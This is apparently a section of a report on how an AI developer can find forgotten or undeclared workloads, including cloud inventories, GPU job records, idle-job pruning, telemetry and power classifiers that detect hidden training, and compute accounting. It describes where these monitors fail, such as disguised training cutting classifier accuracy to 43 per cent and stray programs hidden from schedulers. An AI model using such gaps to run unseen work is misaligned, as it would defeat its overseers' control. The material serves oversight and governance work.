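Google's tool examines only the projects inside a customer's organisation, so it misses any account an engineer opens with another provider, or with Google under a private email address. Microsoft warns that unless a company restricts who can create tenants, a well-intentioned employee can set one up that the company does not govern or see.

Microsoft offers a partial remedy, a list of "related tenants" that its software builds from observable connections to a customer's main tenant. Microsoft says the list is not a definitive inventory of what the customer owns. It would be good at finding the dangerous kind of test tenant, one whose applications can reach company systems. A tenant with no such connection would not appear, but it could still contain a copy of a model that someone had uploaded from a laptop.

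An inventory can have high reported coverage and still omit forgotten environments. Microsoft reports that it centrally tracks more than 98 per cent of its production infrastructure. It also says that about 80 per cent of its software assets enter the inventory when they are created and that a second process adds the rest within 24 hours. But the 98 per cent figure covers only production, and abandoned environments at an AI developer are more likely to be test environments. The figure is also a share of a total that can include only infrastructure already in some record.

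Payment records can help find forgotten environments because they come from outside the engineering department. A finance team can compare what the company pays each cloud provider with the cost of the accounts on its inventory, and investigate any difference. It should also check employees' expense claims, since an engineer who pays for a server with a personal card may be reimbursed for months without the account ever appearing on a company invoice.

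## Job records from GPU clusters

A bill can show a developer that it is paying for eight GPUs, but not what they are doing. Inside a research cluster, the next place to look is the scheduler's job records, which also show the hardware each job used and how the job ended. However, the Slurm scheduler has no dedicated field for the model or for whether anybody still wants the result.

### What a job record leaves out

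*OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026), a Harvard study, describes a tool that recommends which GPUs to use for serving a language model. Balamurugan and Bush collected the history of 500,000 jobs from all users of the Kempner AI cluster, a shared research cluster that runs Slurm. For about 92 per cent of jobs, the history included statistics on how heavily the job had used its hardware, but it did not give the model or the rate at which the job was producing text. Only 903 jobs, fewer than one in 500, could be identified as resembling vLLM, a common program for serving language models.

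The real number of model servers could be much higher. Balamurugan and Bush chose not to read users' submitted scripts, for privacy reasons, so they would probably have missed a server named "test3". An employer is freer to read its own staff's scripts, and many of those would name the model. Even then, a script shows what its author meant to do when they wrote it, so Ruth's script from March would not reflect any change of plan by October.

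Users can fill some of the gaps if the company asks them to. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, studied a cluster at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and added job and model types that users had supplied to the scheduler's data. Other fields remained patchy. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analysed the public version of the same data and found the job identifier empty in 89 per cent of the records they used. Without an identifier, it is hard to tell whether 300 short records are 300 separate experiments or one forgotten script that starts every night. (Alibaba cleaned the data before releasing it, so its internal records may be more complete.)

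The way a job ended can also mislead. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that a single project used to develop medical language models. Cancelled jobs took up 73.5 per cent of the GPU time. The researchers explain that staff set a generous maximum length for each training run, followed its progress and stopped it once the model had learned enough, so the cancellations were a sign of supervision rather than waste.

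The record of a job that ran until the scheduler cut it off doesn't show whether its owner had forgotten it. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports that 34 per cent of jobs at one university cluster were cut off this way. Some owners had planned it, for instance by saving checkpoints and letting the job use all its time, while others had underestimated how long the work would take.

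Kubernetes has a related limitation. It runs programs in units called pods, and a pod that requests four GPUs gets four, even if it uses them only 20 per cent of the time. *The problem nobody talks about* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, explains that the scheduler does not take actual utilisation into account. When it has to evict pods to make room, it chooses them by priority alone, so a forgotten pod is no more likely to be evicted than a busy one of equal priority.

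### How much reserved GPU time is idle

Measurements from GPUs can show whether a job is doing anything, but the result depends on which measure is used. Sheinberg and colleagues tested nvidia-smi, the usual command for checking a GPU. The A100 GPUs in their cluster each have 108 processing units, and a job that keeps just one of them busy can appear as 100 per cent utilisation, because the command measures how much of the time anything is running. The researchers used a finer measure, the share of processing units at work, and sampled it ten times a second.

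The definition of "idle" matters even more. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) counts a five-second pause as idle, while Sheinberg and colleagues also report jobs that never used their GPUs.

| Cluster | Size and period | Definition of idle or low use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI cluster, Lei and colleagues | 756 GPUs, 31 days in February and March 2026 | Program loaded, but activity under 5% and data traffic under 1 GB per second for at least 5 seconds | 19.7% of the time that programs were loaded, and 10.7% of the energy |
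| University cluster, Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 GPUs, 10 days in autumn 2024 | No GPU activity during the whole job | 2.82% of reserved GPU time |
| SAKURAONE, Konishi and colleagues | 800 GPUs, early 2025 | Utilisation under 20% | 69% of the time in one-machine jobs, 1.1% in jobs on 17 to 32 machines |
| Alibaba, Li and colleagues | 155,410 GPUs, six months | No cut-off; share of processing units at work | Median of 6% for models serving live requests |

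Lei and colleagues looked at jobs of at least two hours and separated two conditions that look the same in a simple activity reading. For 24 per cent of the time that jobs held GPUs, no program was loaded on them, often because the job was still downloading data or preparing it elsewhere. For another 15 per cent, a program was loaded but doing almost nothing. This 15 per cent of all reserved time is the same as the 19.7 per cent of loaded time in the table. A forgotten reservation would fall into the first group, and Ruth's endpoint, with a model in memory and no prompts arriving, into the second.

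In one job that the researchers traced, the GPU drew about 110 watts while the program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts after it ended. A power reading could therefore help to detect a program that is still loaded, but not to establish that the program is unwanted. Most of the pauses had ordinary explanations. Nearly half came just after data had moved between the GPU and the rest of its machine, and another 17 per cent followed network traffic to storage or other machines, so the programs were probably waiting for data.

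The university figure of 2.82 per cent is more relevant to a search for forgotten jobs. About 18 per cent of the 7,399 jobs never used their GPUs, but most of those lasted less than a minute. Only 0.6 per cent of all jobs, or roughly 44, were completely idle for more than eight hours, and they held 2.15 per cent of the reserved GPU time. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that some users had requested a GPU by accident or reserved one they turned out not to need. An administrator could contact the owners of these 44 jobs in an afternoon. But a list of completely idle jobs would miss an endpoint that had answered a single prompt, because its GPU would have been briefly active.

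SAKURAONE is the closest of the four to an AI developer's cluster, since a single team used it to train and test language models. Its large training runs kept their GPUs almost constantly busy, but its small jobs did not, because they included preparing data and evaluating models, where much of the work happens on ordinary processors or in storage. Each machine had eight GPUs, the same as Ruth's server. A forgotten job of that size would have looked like the other small jobs, which spent most of their time under the 20 per cent line. It would not have stood out in the totals either, because one-machine jobs made up 77 per cent of all jobs but 1.8 per cent of GPU time.

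Development sessions, in which engineers write and test code interactively, would be the first group to examine at Alibaba. They ran longer than any other kind of work and used their hardware least. Almost all had high priority, which protects a job from eviction, because engineers don't want to lose unsaved work. An abandoned session would have the same long run time, low hardware use and protection from eviction as one that its owner still uses every day.

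Zhang and Liao report that in 52.7 per cent of about 40 million records in the Alibaba data, a job occupied GPUs but never became ready to run, even though its machine had enough GPUs. This is a share of records, not of GPU time, so a brief failed start counts as much as a server that stays on for months. Half of the records list a duration of about 25 minutes or less. The figure does not mean that half of Alibaba's GPUs were wasted, though it is useful to someone designing a scheduler.

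### Idle jobs that people want, and busy ones that nobody does

None of these studies counted orphaned jobs, because their data didn't include whether anyone still wanted each job. Using idle time as a substitute would miss orphaned jobs that are still computing and wrongly count idle jobs that someone still wants.

Companies keep a lot of hardware idle on purpose. Alibaba's departments reserve more GPUs than they normally need so that they can handle daytime peaks, special events and the failure of other machines. This idle standby capacity reached 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. Runway, which trains video-generation models, has a similar daily cycle. Dorsey and Kafonek (2026) describe in *Borrowing the Night* how it lends GPUs from its public service to researchers when traffic is low and takes them back before the morning peak. Permanently shutting down these machines overnight would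 cause an outage a few hours later.

An orphaned job, however, can be very busy. A script that resubmits an evaluation every night will use its GPUs heavily, whether or not anyone reads the results. An endpoint may receive steady traffic from a colleague's program that has also been forgotten. Balamurugan and Bush found that jobs on the Harvard cluster that looked like model serving had a median GPU utilisation of 83 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for all jobs. The serving figure is far above Alibaba's 6 per cent, partly because the two studies probably used different measures, and the gap suggests that no single level of activity is typical of a model server.

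Comparing job records with the staff list would be a better start. A job is worth asking about if the person who submitted it has left or changed teams, however busy its GPUs are. This would find the nightly evaluation if the script runs under the employee's own name. If it runs under a service account, the company first has to find out who is responsible for that account.

### Runway's quotas and its physical machines

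Even complete job records cover only what passes through the scheduler. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) explains how this causes problems at Runway, where research teams share large GPU clusters.

Runway uses Kueue, an add-on to Kubernetes that tracks each team's GPU quota. When someone submits a job, Kueue admits it if enough quota is free and otherwise makes it wait. The ordinary Kubernetes scheduler then finds machines for the admitted job. A shared queue can borrow quota that teams are not using. In Runway's example, one team uses 64 of its 80 GPUs, another uses 24 of its 40, and a third uses none of its 32, so 64 GPUs are available to lend. Lending helped Runway raise its GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points.

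The arrangement depends on the ledger matching the hardware, and Kafonek and Dorsey describe several ways a mismatch can arise. One configuration file sets the teams' quotas and another sets the number of machines, so a change to one can leave the other out of date. The ledger can also show quota as free before the previous job has finished shutting down, and evicting a job can take 20 to 30 minutes. The cause that matters most here is that Kueue does not count the GPUs used by some programs, such as system components, background programs that run on every machine, and pods that engineers start for debugging.

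A forgotten debugging pod is a small shadow deployment. An engineer might start one to investigate a crash, load a model into it and leave it running. The ledger would still show its GPU as free. The first sign of trouble would come when Kueue admits a job but Kubernetes can't find a machine for it, a state Runway calls "admitted but pending". If the cluster has spare machines, that may never happen.

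Runway's main safeguard is an automatic check that blocks configuration changes allocating more GPUs to teams than the cluster has. Kafonek and Dorsey credit it with avoiding more incidents than any other check. But it only compares the two configuration files, so it would miss a debugging pod, which appears in neither. Runway also built tools that display the ledger and the physical state of the cluster side by side. These would be more likely to expose the pod, since its GPU would be free in the ledger but in use on the cluster.

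When an administrator cuts a team's quota, Kueue generally leaves running jobs alone and takes GPUs back only when new jobs need them. If a manager closed a project by setting its quota to zero, its jobs could keep running without approval, at least on a quiet cluster. Jobs in the shared queue are more likely to be stopped, because a team that wants back the GPUs it lent can have those jobs evicted. This removes some leftover jobs, but it also interrupts work that people still want.

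### GPU memory with no visible owner at H Company

In *VRAM Ghost Busting*, Benedetti, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they tracked down missing work at the AI company H Company. Neither the scheduler nor the usual command for inspecting a GPU showed it.

A researcher at H Company had just booked a machine with eight GPUs when a job ran out of memory while loading a model. Nothing else should have been running on the machine, but nvidia-smi showed about 80 gigabytes in use on the first GPU, nearly all its memory, and smaller amounts on the other seven. It listed no process using this memory. Over the following weeks, staff kept finding the same thing on machines that SkyPilot, the software the company uses to assign jobs, listed as idle.

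Kubernetes listed no pods on the affected machine, so the engineers checked for running containers on the machine itself. Several were still active, minutes or hours after Kubernetes had deleted the pods they belonged to. They contained more than 30 threads (strands of a running program) that Linux could not kill because each was waiting for the system to finish an operation.

The thread names suggested a fault in the GPU software, and the team lost time following that lead. The useful clue was that all 33 threads were waiting to read a file through a system that makes remote cloud storage look like a local folder. When the engineers forced those connections closed on a test machine, the stuck programs exited within seconds and freed the GPU memory.

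The cause was a small programming mistake in SkyPilot. A helper program set up each connection and passed it to rclone, the program that fetched the files, but kept a copy. When memory ran short, Linux shut rclone down. Linux should then have cancelled the outstanding requests, but it does so only when no program holds the connection open, and the helper's copy kept it open. On one machine with a single active user cluster, the team counted 17 copies left over from earlier connections. The stuck programs kept their GPU memory while waiting for an answer that could never come.

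As a stopgap, H Company wrote a script that looked for occupied memory on idle GPU machines and closed the stuck connections. A few machines also needed a restart. The permanent fix was about a dozen lines of code that make the helper close its copy. The company had seen no recurrence when it published its account in June 2026.

These jobs were orphaned even though no one had left the company. Their owners could reasonably assume the jobs had ended, since the pods were gone. The stuck programs did no work, so the damage was limited to wasted hardware and crashed jobs. Benedetti and colleagues do not give the number of machines affected. The case shows that a machine the scheduler lists as free may still hold leftover programs, because the list only reflects what the scheduler has assigned. Checking these machines for occupied GPU memory takes little effort, and a developer could do it routinely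 instead of waiting for a researcher's job to crash.

### Stopping idle jobs automatically

Some companies no longer rely on people to notice idle jobs and instead use software to shut them down. GPU-pruner, an open-source tool that Red Hat described in August 2026, does this for Kubernetes. Suppose Ruth had put her endpoint on her company's Kubernetes cluster instead of a rented server, and the last prompt had arrived at 2 p.m.

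GPU-pruner regularly checks each GPU's activity. By default, it treats a pod as idle if its GPU's recorded activity has stayed below 1 per cent for 35 minutes, so Ruth's endpoint would qualify at about 2.35. The pod must also be more than 35 minutes old, which gives new jobs time to start.

GPU-pruner then follows the pod's records up to the parent object that controls it, such as a service or a notebook. If only the pod were deleted, Kubernetes would normally start another in its place.

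If the administrators have turned on warnings, a message goes to a Slack channel and the owner has a grace period to ask for more time. If nobody responds, GPU-pruner sets the number of running copies to zero. The GPU becomes available to others, but the endpoint's configuration stays in place, so anyone with permission can start it again.

This design suits orphaned jobs because it stops a job unless someone objects. After Ruth leaves, the endpoint will still stop even if the warning goes to the wrong person or to nobody. The drawback is that it can also stop a job that is still needed if the engineer responsible is on a flight and can't object.

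Other tools use different thresholds. AMD, which makes GPUs, gives an example in which its resource manager terminates a job that uses less than 10 per cent of its allocated GPU computing for 15 minutes. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing*, describe a small research cluster at RMIT University in Melbourne and count a machine as idle if its GPU use stays under 5 per cent for 30 minutes.

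These differences determine which jobs are shut down. An endpoint that receives one request every 20 minutes, and uses its GPU heavily for a minute to answer it, would be shut down between requests under AMD's example settings. GPU-pruner's settings would leave it running indefinitely, because every 35-minute window contains at least one burst of activity. Under Lei and colleagues' five-second definition, it would be idle about 95 per cent of the time. AMD's settings would free more hardware but be risky for a public service. At Alibaba, where the median activity for live services was 6 per cent, a large share of them could fall below a 10 per cent threshold during quiet periods.

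| Job | Does anyone want it? | Likely result with GPU-pruner's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten notebook or endpoint that receives no requests | No | Stops |
| Forgotten endpoint that receives a test prompt every ten minutes | No | Keeps running |
| Evaluation that a former employee's script starts every night | No | Keeps running, because it is busy whenever it exists |
| Forgotten pod with no parent object | No | May keep running; support for these is incomplete |
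| H Company's stuck programs | No | Not found, because Kubernetes lists no pod |
| Ruth's real endpoint, on a rented server | No | Not found, because it is outside the cluster |
| Large model that takes an hour to load | Yes | May stop before it is ready, unless someone objects |
| Spare copy of a live service, kept in case the main one fails | Yes | Stops, unless someone objects or an administrator has excluded it |

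A faulty set-up can also hide jobs from GPU-pruner. Red Hat warns that the monitoring system may label each measurement with the name of the program that collected it instead of the job that used the GPU. GPU-pruner can then fail to match an idle GPU to its job. Administrators also have to maintain by hand the list of Slack contacts for each team's area of the cluster, and it goes out of date when people move.

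Reducing an endpoint to zero copies stops the job, but the employee's checkpoint stays in storage, and the service account, its permissions and the configuration also remain. The owner can then easily restart the model after a holiday, but somebody else could also restart a helpful-only model without asking why it had stopped. After a shutdown, a developer that worries more about forgotten models than wasted hardware should decide what to delete.

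Red Hat's team had not yet used GPU-pruner on its own production cluster when it published the description, so there are no results on how often the tool stops the wrong job. GPU-pruner has a trial mode that lists idle jobs without stopping them. An AI developer could run this mode for a month and ask the owner of each listed job whether they still needed it. The answers would show what share of idle jobs nobody wants, which none of the studies above measured, but the list would miss orphaned jobs that are still busy.

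## Experiments on recognising undeclared work

Checks for idle GPUs miss unapproved jobs that keep the GPUs busy. One way to find such jobs is to infer from physical measurements what kind of computing a GPU is doing, and compare that with what the job's owner declared. Researchers usually distinguish training, inference (running a trained model to get answers) and everything else, such as scientific simulation or video processing.

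Much of this research is meant to help regulators catch companies secretly training large models, so the researchers also test disguised work, which they identify less accurately. Well-meaning staff have no reason to disguise a job, so the results on undisguised work are more relevant to them.

### Why training looks different

Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the GPU runs an input through the model to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) concludes that training needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

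Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identify the optimizer update as the most distinctive feature of training. They expect its speed to depend mainly on how fast the GPU can move data to and from memory. The processing units have less to do during the update, so the power draw dips briefly. Training on many GPUs also has a slower cycle, because the GPUs calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put this cycle at about one second. A service that answers users has no such steady cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

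How hard a GPU is working is, on its own, a poor indicator of whether it is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on one type of GPU, and 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic in the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

### Nine routine counters

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the routine measurements that hardware provides. They took nine readings from each GPU once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow a job, and none of them reveals the model or the data.

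The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 that were neither, including simulations, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs. For each 30-second window of readings, their software calculated 166 statistics, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, then labelled the window as training or not. The researchers tested it only on runs it had not learned from.

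The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). These figures cover every run, including 421 in which the researchers had disguised the training.

On undisguised work the results were better in most tests. The classifier made no mistakes on new runs if it had learned from the same GPU models, and it was more than 99 per cent accurate on a GPU model it had never seen. When the workload itself was new to it, accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. That last figure is probably the best guide for a research laboratory, where staff keep starting new kinds of work. (With unfamiliar disguises, accuracy fell as low as 43 per cent.)

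For *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected data on 3,430 undisguised training jobs from a working cluster. Given one minute of GPU readings from the middle of a job, their random forest was about 93 per cent accurate at identifying which of 26 neural network designs the job was training. With readings from the first minute, the best result was about 83 per cent, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. A developer would therefore do better to classify a job once it is well under way.

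Rahman and Tajdari's runs were much simpler than work on a real research cluster. They lasted less than three minutes on average and used at most eight GPUs in one machine. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test services with many simultaneous users or data-processing pipelines. AI developers run many of both, so even 97.6 per cent may be optimistic there.

### A probe on the power cable

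Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200, a data-centre GPU, and took about ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI tasks. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training.

The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models it had not learned from. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with only one reading in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

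A regulator would value an outside sensor because a company could falsify readings from its own software. A developer looking for forgotten jobs needs one less, since honest staff don't tamper with the built-in counters. Fitting thousands of GPUs with sensors would also be expensive.

The study covers only one GPU, and the models in its inference recordings read prompts but never generated answers. Generating answers is much of what a real endpoint does, so the 97 per cent may not apply to an endpoint like Ruth's.

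### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs only examples of the declared work, which was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200 running a small language model. His software learned what the current looked like during the declared work and scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. It raised an alarm if three of five successive windows scored above a threshold.

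The software flagged all the undisguised training that Kimpson used to check it. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 periods of training that he had placed within declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the GPU was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it was generating text, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate during generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for one GPU.

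The method also depends on complete and up-to-date examples of legitimate work. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the examples, the software flagged all prompt-reading. When he used a short recording from a single day, it flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days. In a laboratory where the legitimate work changes every week, someone would have to keep recording new examples or accept constant false alarms.

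A forgotten job could cause the opposite problem. When training made up 7 per cent of the examples the monitor learned from, it no longer flagged a separate run of full fine-tuning (further training of all of a model's weights). If an abandoned training job was running while a developer recorded the examples, the monitor could miss that job indefinitely. Kimpson recommends running some known training from time to time to check that the alarm still works.

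### Type and approval

Even a classifier that identified every type of work perfectly could not distinguish approved training from unapproved training. Many of an AI developer's GPUs may be running approved training, so the label "training" is useful only if it contradicts what someone declared.

| Job | Declared | Observed | Would the classifier reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiment that has used up its GPU time and continues on another training project's quota | Training | Training | No |
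| The same experiment on a quota meant for evaluations | Inference | Training | Yes |
| Former employee's script that still runs an evaluation every night | Inference | Inference | No |
| Ruth's endpoint | Inference | Inference | No |
| Forgotten endpoint on a machine listed as free | Nothing | Inference | Yes, while it is answering prompts |

Ruth's endpoint only did the kind of work her manager had approved, and its power draw did not change when the two weeks ended or when she left. For the endpoint on a supposedly free machine, H Company's check for occupied GPU memory would be simpler and would also work between prompts.

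The comparison also needs a declaration, which a developer could get by asking staff to choose "training", "inference" or "other" when they submit a job. This would take seconds, but people copy old scripts, so some contradictions would just be labels that nobody had updated.

In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) come closer to asking whether work was approved. They examine whether a program resembles what the user or group normally runs, and whether it resembles what people normally run for the project. They compare the program files themselves using a "fuzzy hash", a short code that stays similar when a file changes slightly. In a test with 5,333 program files from 92 scientific applications, their classifier scored 90 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

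A sudden change in the programs running on a project's GPUs might reveal that someone is using them for something else. Checking for such changes would do little to find leftover jobs, because a script that has run the same evaluation every night for a year shows no change. The check would be much more likely to flag a researcher who starts a new approved project.

### Ten real cases in 10,000 machine-days

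Suppose staff have declared 10,000 machine-days as inference (a machine-day is one machine running for one day), but ten of them contain undeclared training. The developer checks all 10,000 with a classifier that has the recall and false-positive rate Rahman and Tajdari reported.

If 10 of 10,000 machine-days contain undeclared work, a detector that catches 98.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of the rest would raise about 10 true alarms and 306 false ones. Only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

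Machine-days with only declared work outnumber those with undeclared work by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the real cases do. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same point about intrusion-detection software and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

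The alarms would still be useful, because the developer would have to check only 316 machine-days instead of 10,000 and would find nearly all the undeclared training among them. If each check took ten minutes, all of them would take about 53 hours. That might be acceptable once a year, but staff who had to do it every week would probably start dismissing alarms without looking.

The result depends heavily on how common undeclared training is, and nobody has published a figure. If 100 of the 10,000 machine-days included undeclared training, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

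The error rates are uncertain too. The 3.06 per cent comes from a collection of runs that included disguised training, and a classifier trained only on undisguised work might raise fewer false alarms. Kimpson found a large difference when he tried Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings. The version trained on disguised examples labelled all of the prompt-reading as training, while the version trained without them labelled only 2.4 per cent of it that way. A developer that trusts its staff could reasonably choose the second version, although it is worse at catching disguised training.

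Even so, Rahman and Tajdari's perfect score on familiar, undisguised work would not guarantee zero false alarms. They had 537 runs that were not training. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent per run could make no mistakes on that many runs, yet it would raise about 50 false alarms here. On new workloads, their classifier was wrong 2.4 per cent of the time. If it made mistakes equally often on training and other work, it would raise about 240 false alarms here, not much better than 306.

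The example also treats Rahman and Tajdari's rates, which were measured for 30-second windows, as rates for a whole machine-day. A day contains 2,880 windows, so at 3.06 per cent an average honest machine would have about 88 wrongly labelled windows a day. If one window were enough to raise an alarm, nearly every machine could set one off. The developer therefore has to combine the windows' labels into a single decision for the day.

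### Repeated alarms and a second signal

A developer could require two alarms from separate checks of the same machine-day. If the errors were independent, the chance of two false alarms would be 0.0306 × 0.0306, or less than one in 1,000. The developer would then have about 9 false alarms and still catch nearly all ten real cases, so about half the alarms would be for real cases.

But errors on the same machine are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm is often still there. The classifier that labelled all of Kimpson's prompt-reading as training would have made the same mistake on any number of windows. Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that bulk evaluation, in which a model works through a large set of test questions, can also cycle as training does. A machine that does this every night could cause a false alarm each time.

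The table shows how much this matters. Its figures for repeated errors and the second signal are invented, except for the error rates in the first row.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| Two checks agree; errors independent | 10 | 9 | 51% |
| Two checks agree; 80% of false alarms recur | 10 | 245 | 4% |
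| A second signal agrees; it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of honest work, independently | 9 | 15 | 37% |
| The same second signal, but wrong on half of the first check's false alarms | 9 | 153 | 6% |

Kimpson and colleagues tried a more careful way of combining checks, using simulated power readings for a whole data centre. They compared each five-minute window with 5,000 windows of ordinary work. A window more unusual than about three-quarters of these raised a running score, and any other window lowered it. The alarm sounded only when the score had grown a thousandfold. Two consecutive windows more unusual than all 5,000 would trigger it, but a single odd window would not.

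In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run they were looking for, this method raised three false alarms. At that rate, the 10,000 machine-days would produce about 15. However, the researchers caution that false alarms at a real site could be more closely related than in their simulation, for example if the same background work continued for weeks. Their meter also covers a whole site, so it could not show which job was responsible, and it would respond to approved training as well. (The same team's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power readings to estimate how much computing took place instead of what type it was.)

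A second signal is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first, and the software that a job loads is one candidate. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that records this software on LUMI, a European supercomputer, on 13,448 jobs run by 12 volunteers. The tool identified a program with an uninformative name as a copy of a known climate model. For programs written in Python, the main language of AI research, it recorded which add-on packages each one loaded.

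The power draw of a bulk evaluation might resemble training, but its script would probably not load the packages that change a model's weights. The two signals would then conflict, and the developer could dismiss the alarm. The signals would be less independent if staff used one large script for both training and evaluation, since it might load the same packages either way. The tool also could not inspect programs inside containers, the isolated environments in which Kubernetes runs them, so it would miss many AI jobs without further work.

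Repeated errors do make false alarms quicker to clear. If the 306 machine-days came from 20 recurring jobs, the developer would need to ask about only 20 jobs. It could then exempt the legitimate ones, much as Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless signals for each site. Each exemption should have an end date and a named owner, or a job that was legitimate when checked could carry on unnoticed after its owner leaves.

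## Calculations of what accounting can miss

A developer can scan its networks, check its job records and classify its workloads, and still not know how much it has missed. One way to limit how much could be missed is compute accounting, which means matching all of a cluster's processor time to known jobs, purposes and owners, then examining whatever is left over. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term for something narrower, an estimate of how much computing a cloud customer has used. Its point that the total puts an upper limit on a workload's size, even if nobody can identify the workload, also applies here.

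### The balance

For a cluster over any period,

capacity = attributed work + known idle time + downtime + unexplained remainder.

The table applies this to a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 GPUs over 30 days, which has 20,000 × 720 = 14.4 million GPU-hours. The split between the terms is illustrative.

| Term | GPU-hours | Where to measure it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 14,400,000 | Hardware inventory, multiplied by hours | Retired GPUs stay on the list, or new ones are missing |
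| Attributed work | 12,960,000 | Job records, joined to lists of current projects and staff | The project or owner is out of date |
| Known idle time | 1,008,000 | Readings that show no program and no memory in use | The scheduler lists a GPU as free while a program still holds it |
| Downtime | 288,000 | Maintenance and fault records | A machine counts as both down and in use |
| Unexplained remainder | 144,000 | Subtraction | It includes the errors in every other term |

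The remainder is informative only if the company measures the other four terms separately, which Slurm's standard report does not do. According to SchedMD's *sreport*, idle time is any time when a machine was neither allocated, down nor reserved for a waiting job, so it includes the remainder. Nielsen (2021), in *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, posted one day's report from a working cluster, with 98.22 per cent of processor time allocated, 0.11 per cent down and 1.67 per cent reserved, which adds up to exactly 100. Such a report would still add up if a stray program were running on a machine listed as free.

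Slurm can also hide an inconsistency in its figures. If a job still holds a processor that administrators have taken out of service, the time counts as both allocated and down. When allocated time and downtime add up to more than the cluster's total, Slurm reduces the downtime figure and writes a warning in a log. To get a real remainder, a developer has to measure idle time on the GPUs themselves, for instance with H Company's check for occupied memory.

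Most proposals for compute accounting come from work on verifying AI rules or treaties. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data-centre operator would argue to an inspector that, after subtracting all the verified work, too little chip time remains for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that declared work would ideally account for all of the computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a version that needs no new hardware, in which a cloud provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. An AI developer could do the same with its own teams and cloud bills.

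Other proposals put the meter on the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that records something like clock cycles. The chip signs each reading with a secret key, so an outsider can tell that the reading is genuine. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates billing records as usable today but on-chip meters as still needing research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari considers them weak against tampering because firmware can access them. That weakness hardly matters in a search among honest staff, who would have no reason to tamper with the counters.

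### What a 1 per cent error can hide

Suppose each of the four measured terms is wrong by half a per cent of capacity, and the errors are unrelated. They would partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(4 × 0.5²) = 1 per cent. In this cluster, 1 per cent is 144,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 200 GPUs running all month. Ruth's eight GPUs would use 5,760 GPU-hours, or 0.04 per cent of capacity, so 25 endpoints like hers would fit within the error. Even a remainder of zero would not rule out such endpoints, because an error in the opposite direction could cancel out their usage.

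One per cent may also be optimistic. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for the energy counter on its A100 GPUs, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses a working tolerance of 5 per cent. An error of that size in GPU-hours would hide 1,000 GPUs. Counting operations instead of hours can be even less accurate. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a training run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory.

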